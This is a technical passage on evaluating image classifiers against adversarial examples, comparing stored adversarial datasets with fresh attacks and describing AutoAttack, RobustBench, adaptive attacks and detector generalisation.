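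A small change to the toy classifier is enough to make a stored adversarial example fail. The classifier's margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, and DeepFool moves the point (0.6, 0.5) to about (0.478, 0.337), where the margin is −0.02. If retraining changes only the constant, from 2.8 to 2.75, the margin at the stored point becomes 0.03 and the new classifier labels it correctly. Accuracy on the stored example rises from 0% to 100%, but the distance an attacker must move the clean point to reach the boundary grows by only 5%, from 0.20 to 0.21.

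A stored PGD example would be harder to correct. With ε = 0.2, PGD moves the same point to (0.4, 0.3), where the new model changes the margin from −0.4 to −0.35 and the label stays wrong. Accuracy on a stored dataset therefore depends on both the new model and how far past the old boundary the attack moved the images.

A model's accuracy on stored adversarial images is an upper limit on its robust accuracy for the same clean images and budget. If the model mislabels a stored image that lies within a budget of ε, it is not robust at that budget on the corresponding clean image. If it labels the stored image correctly, another adversarial example may still exist within the same budget.

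The true figure can be far below this limit. For instance, the transformer ViT-B/16 resisted the stored ImageNet-Patch images but not patches made to attack it specifically.

The same problem applies to REDRL's reconstruction network, G. Passing stored PGD images through G raised ResNet50's accuracy from 2.1% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.3% to 37.8% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy on clean images did not change. These figures show that G removes much of an existing perturbation, but the attacks were not designed to get past G, so the figures do not measure how well it would withstand attacks that were. Souri and colleagues do not present their methods as defences.

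To measure robustness, researchers therefore generate new adversarial examples for every model.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, makes this routine. Its standard version runs:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, which adjusts its own step size.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD**, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. It uses a version of the DLR loss, −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)), where t is the target and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits.
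3. **Targeted FAB**, which looks for the smallest perturbation towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. **Square Attack**, which changes square regions at random and keeps a change if it lowers the margin. It needs no gradients, so it can expose some defences that only mask them.

An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail within the perturbation budget. Once one attack succeeds on an image, AutoAttack can skip the remaining attacks, so most of its running time goes to images that are harder to attack.

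RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its public ranking. It generally admits only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the main causes of gradient masking. In early 2025, the leading CIFAR-10 models in its L-infinity ranking had robust accuracies of roughly 60% to 75% at 8/255. The model from Mądry's team had scored 44% against AutoAttack.

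### Adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness in an unusual defence. An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs around a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. If a defence passes images through G before classifying them, an adaptive attacker computes gradients through both G and the classifier. If a detector rejects suspicious images, the attacker can minimise

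margin + λ · detector score

where a high score means that the image looks suspicious and λ sets the importance of avoiding detection. An image that fools the classifier but triggers the detector then no longer counts as a success.

RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. It aims to list the best available estimate of each model's robust accuracy, so it accepts outside evaluations, especially when AutoAttack warns that its estimate may be too high. If it relied on AutoAttack alone, developers could tune defences to resist AutoAttack without making them robust to other attacks.

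Attack recognition also needs adaptive tests. Dotter and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the recognition network could design images to mislead it. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test this either, so their high accuracies apply to attackers who do not try to hide their method.

### Where stored sets are useful

Testing a model on stored adversarial images takes much less computation than running the attack again. AutoAttack took up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image in Scionis and colleagues' tests. At that rate, attacking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 76 million passes for each model, while testing on a stored copy takes 10,000 forward passes. A model that fails on the stored images has already failed the test, so the longer evaluation may be unnecessary.

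Stored adversarial images also make experiments repeatable. AttackBench found large differences between implementations of the same attack, but two teams that download the same images avoid those differences. Identical images are particularly useful for comparing classifiers under transfer attacks, because the attacker in that setting prepares images without access to the target model.

Training a detector or an attack classifier requires many labelled examples, which a stored set can supply along with their clean originals. The main risk is that the detector learns to recognise only the attacks in the set. Krakover et al. (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, object to detectors that depend on knowing the attack or its parameters, because defenders often lack this information. Their detector needs no labelled adversarial images.

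Some trained detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM images averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, most of them closely related to FGSM. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was only 84.4% on TIPIM, the least similar attack. *FeatureLens* (2025) runs a broader test that includes Carlini-Wagner images and always uses different attacks for training and testing. A similar test could vary the settings of one attack, for example by training on PGD at 4/255 and testing at 16/255, or by changing the step size.

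A detector still needs to be tested against new attacks before anyone relies on it as a defence. To compare its detector with earlier ones, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses their budgets of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD. It then separately tests the detector against adaptive attacks at budgets of up to 8/255.

An attacker who can only query a model may send many slightly different images before finding one that works. *SEA* (2023) identifies attacks from this sequence of queries, which even a well-documented dataset of final images does not contain.
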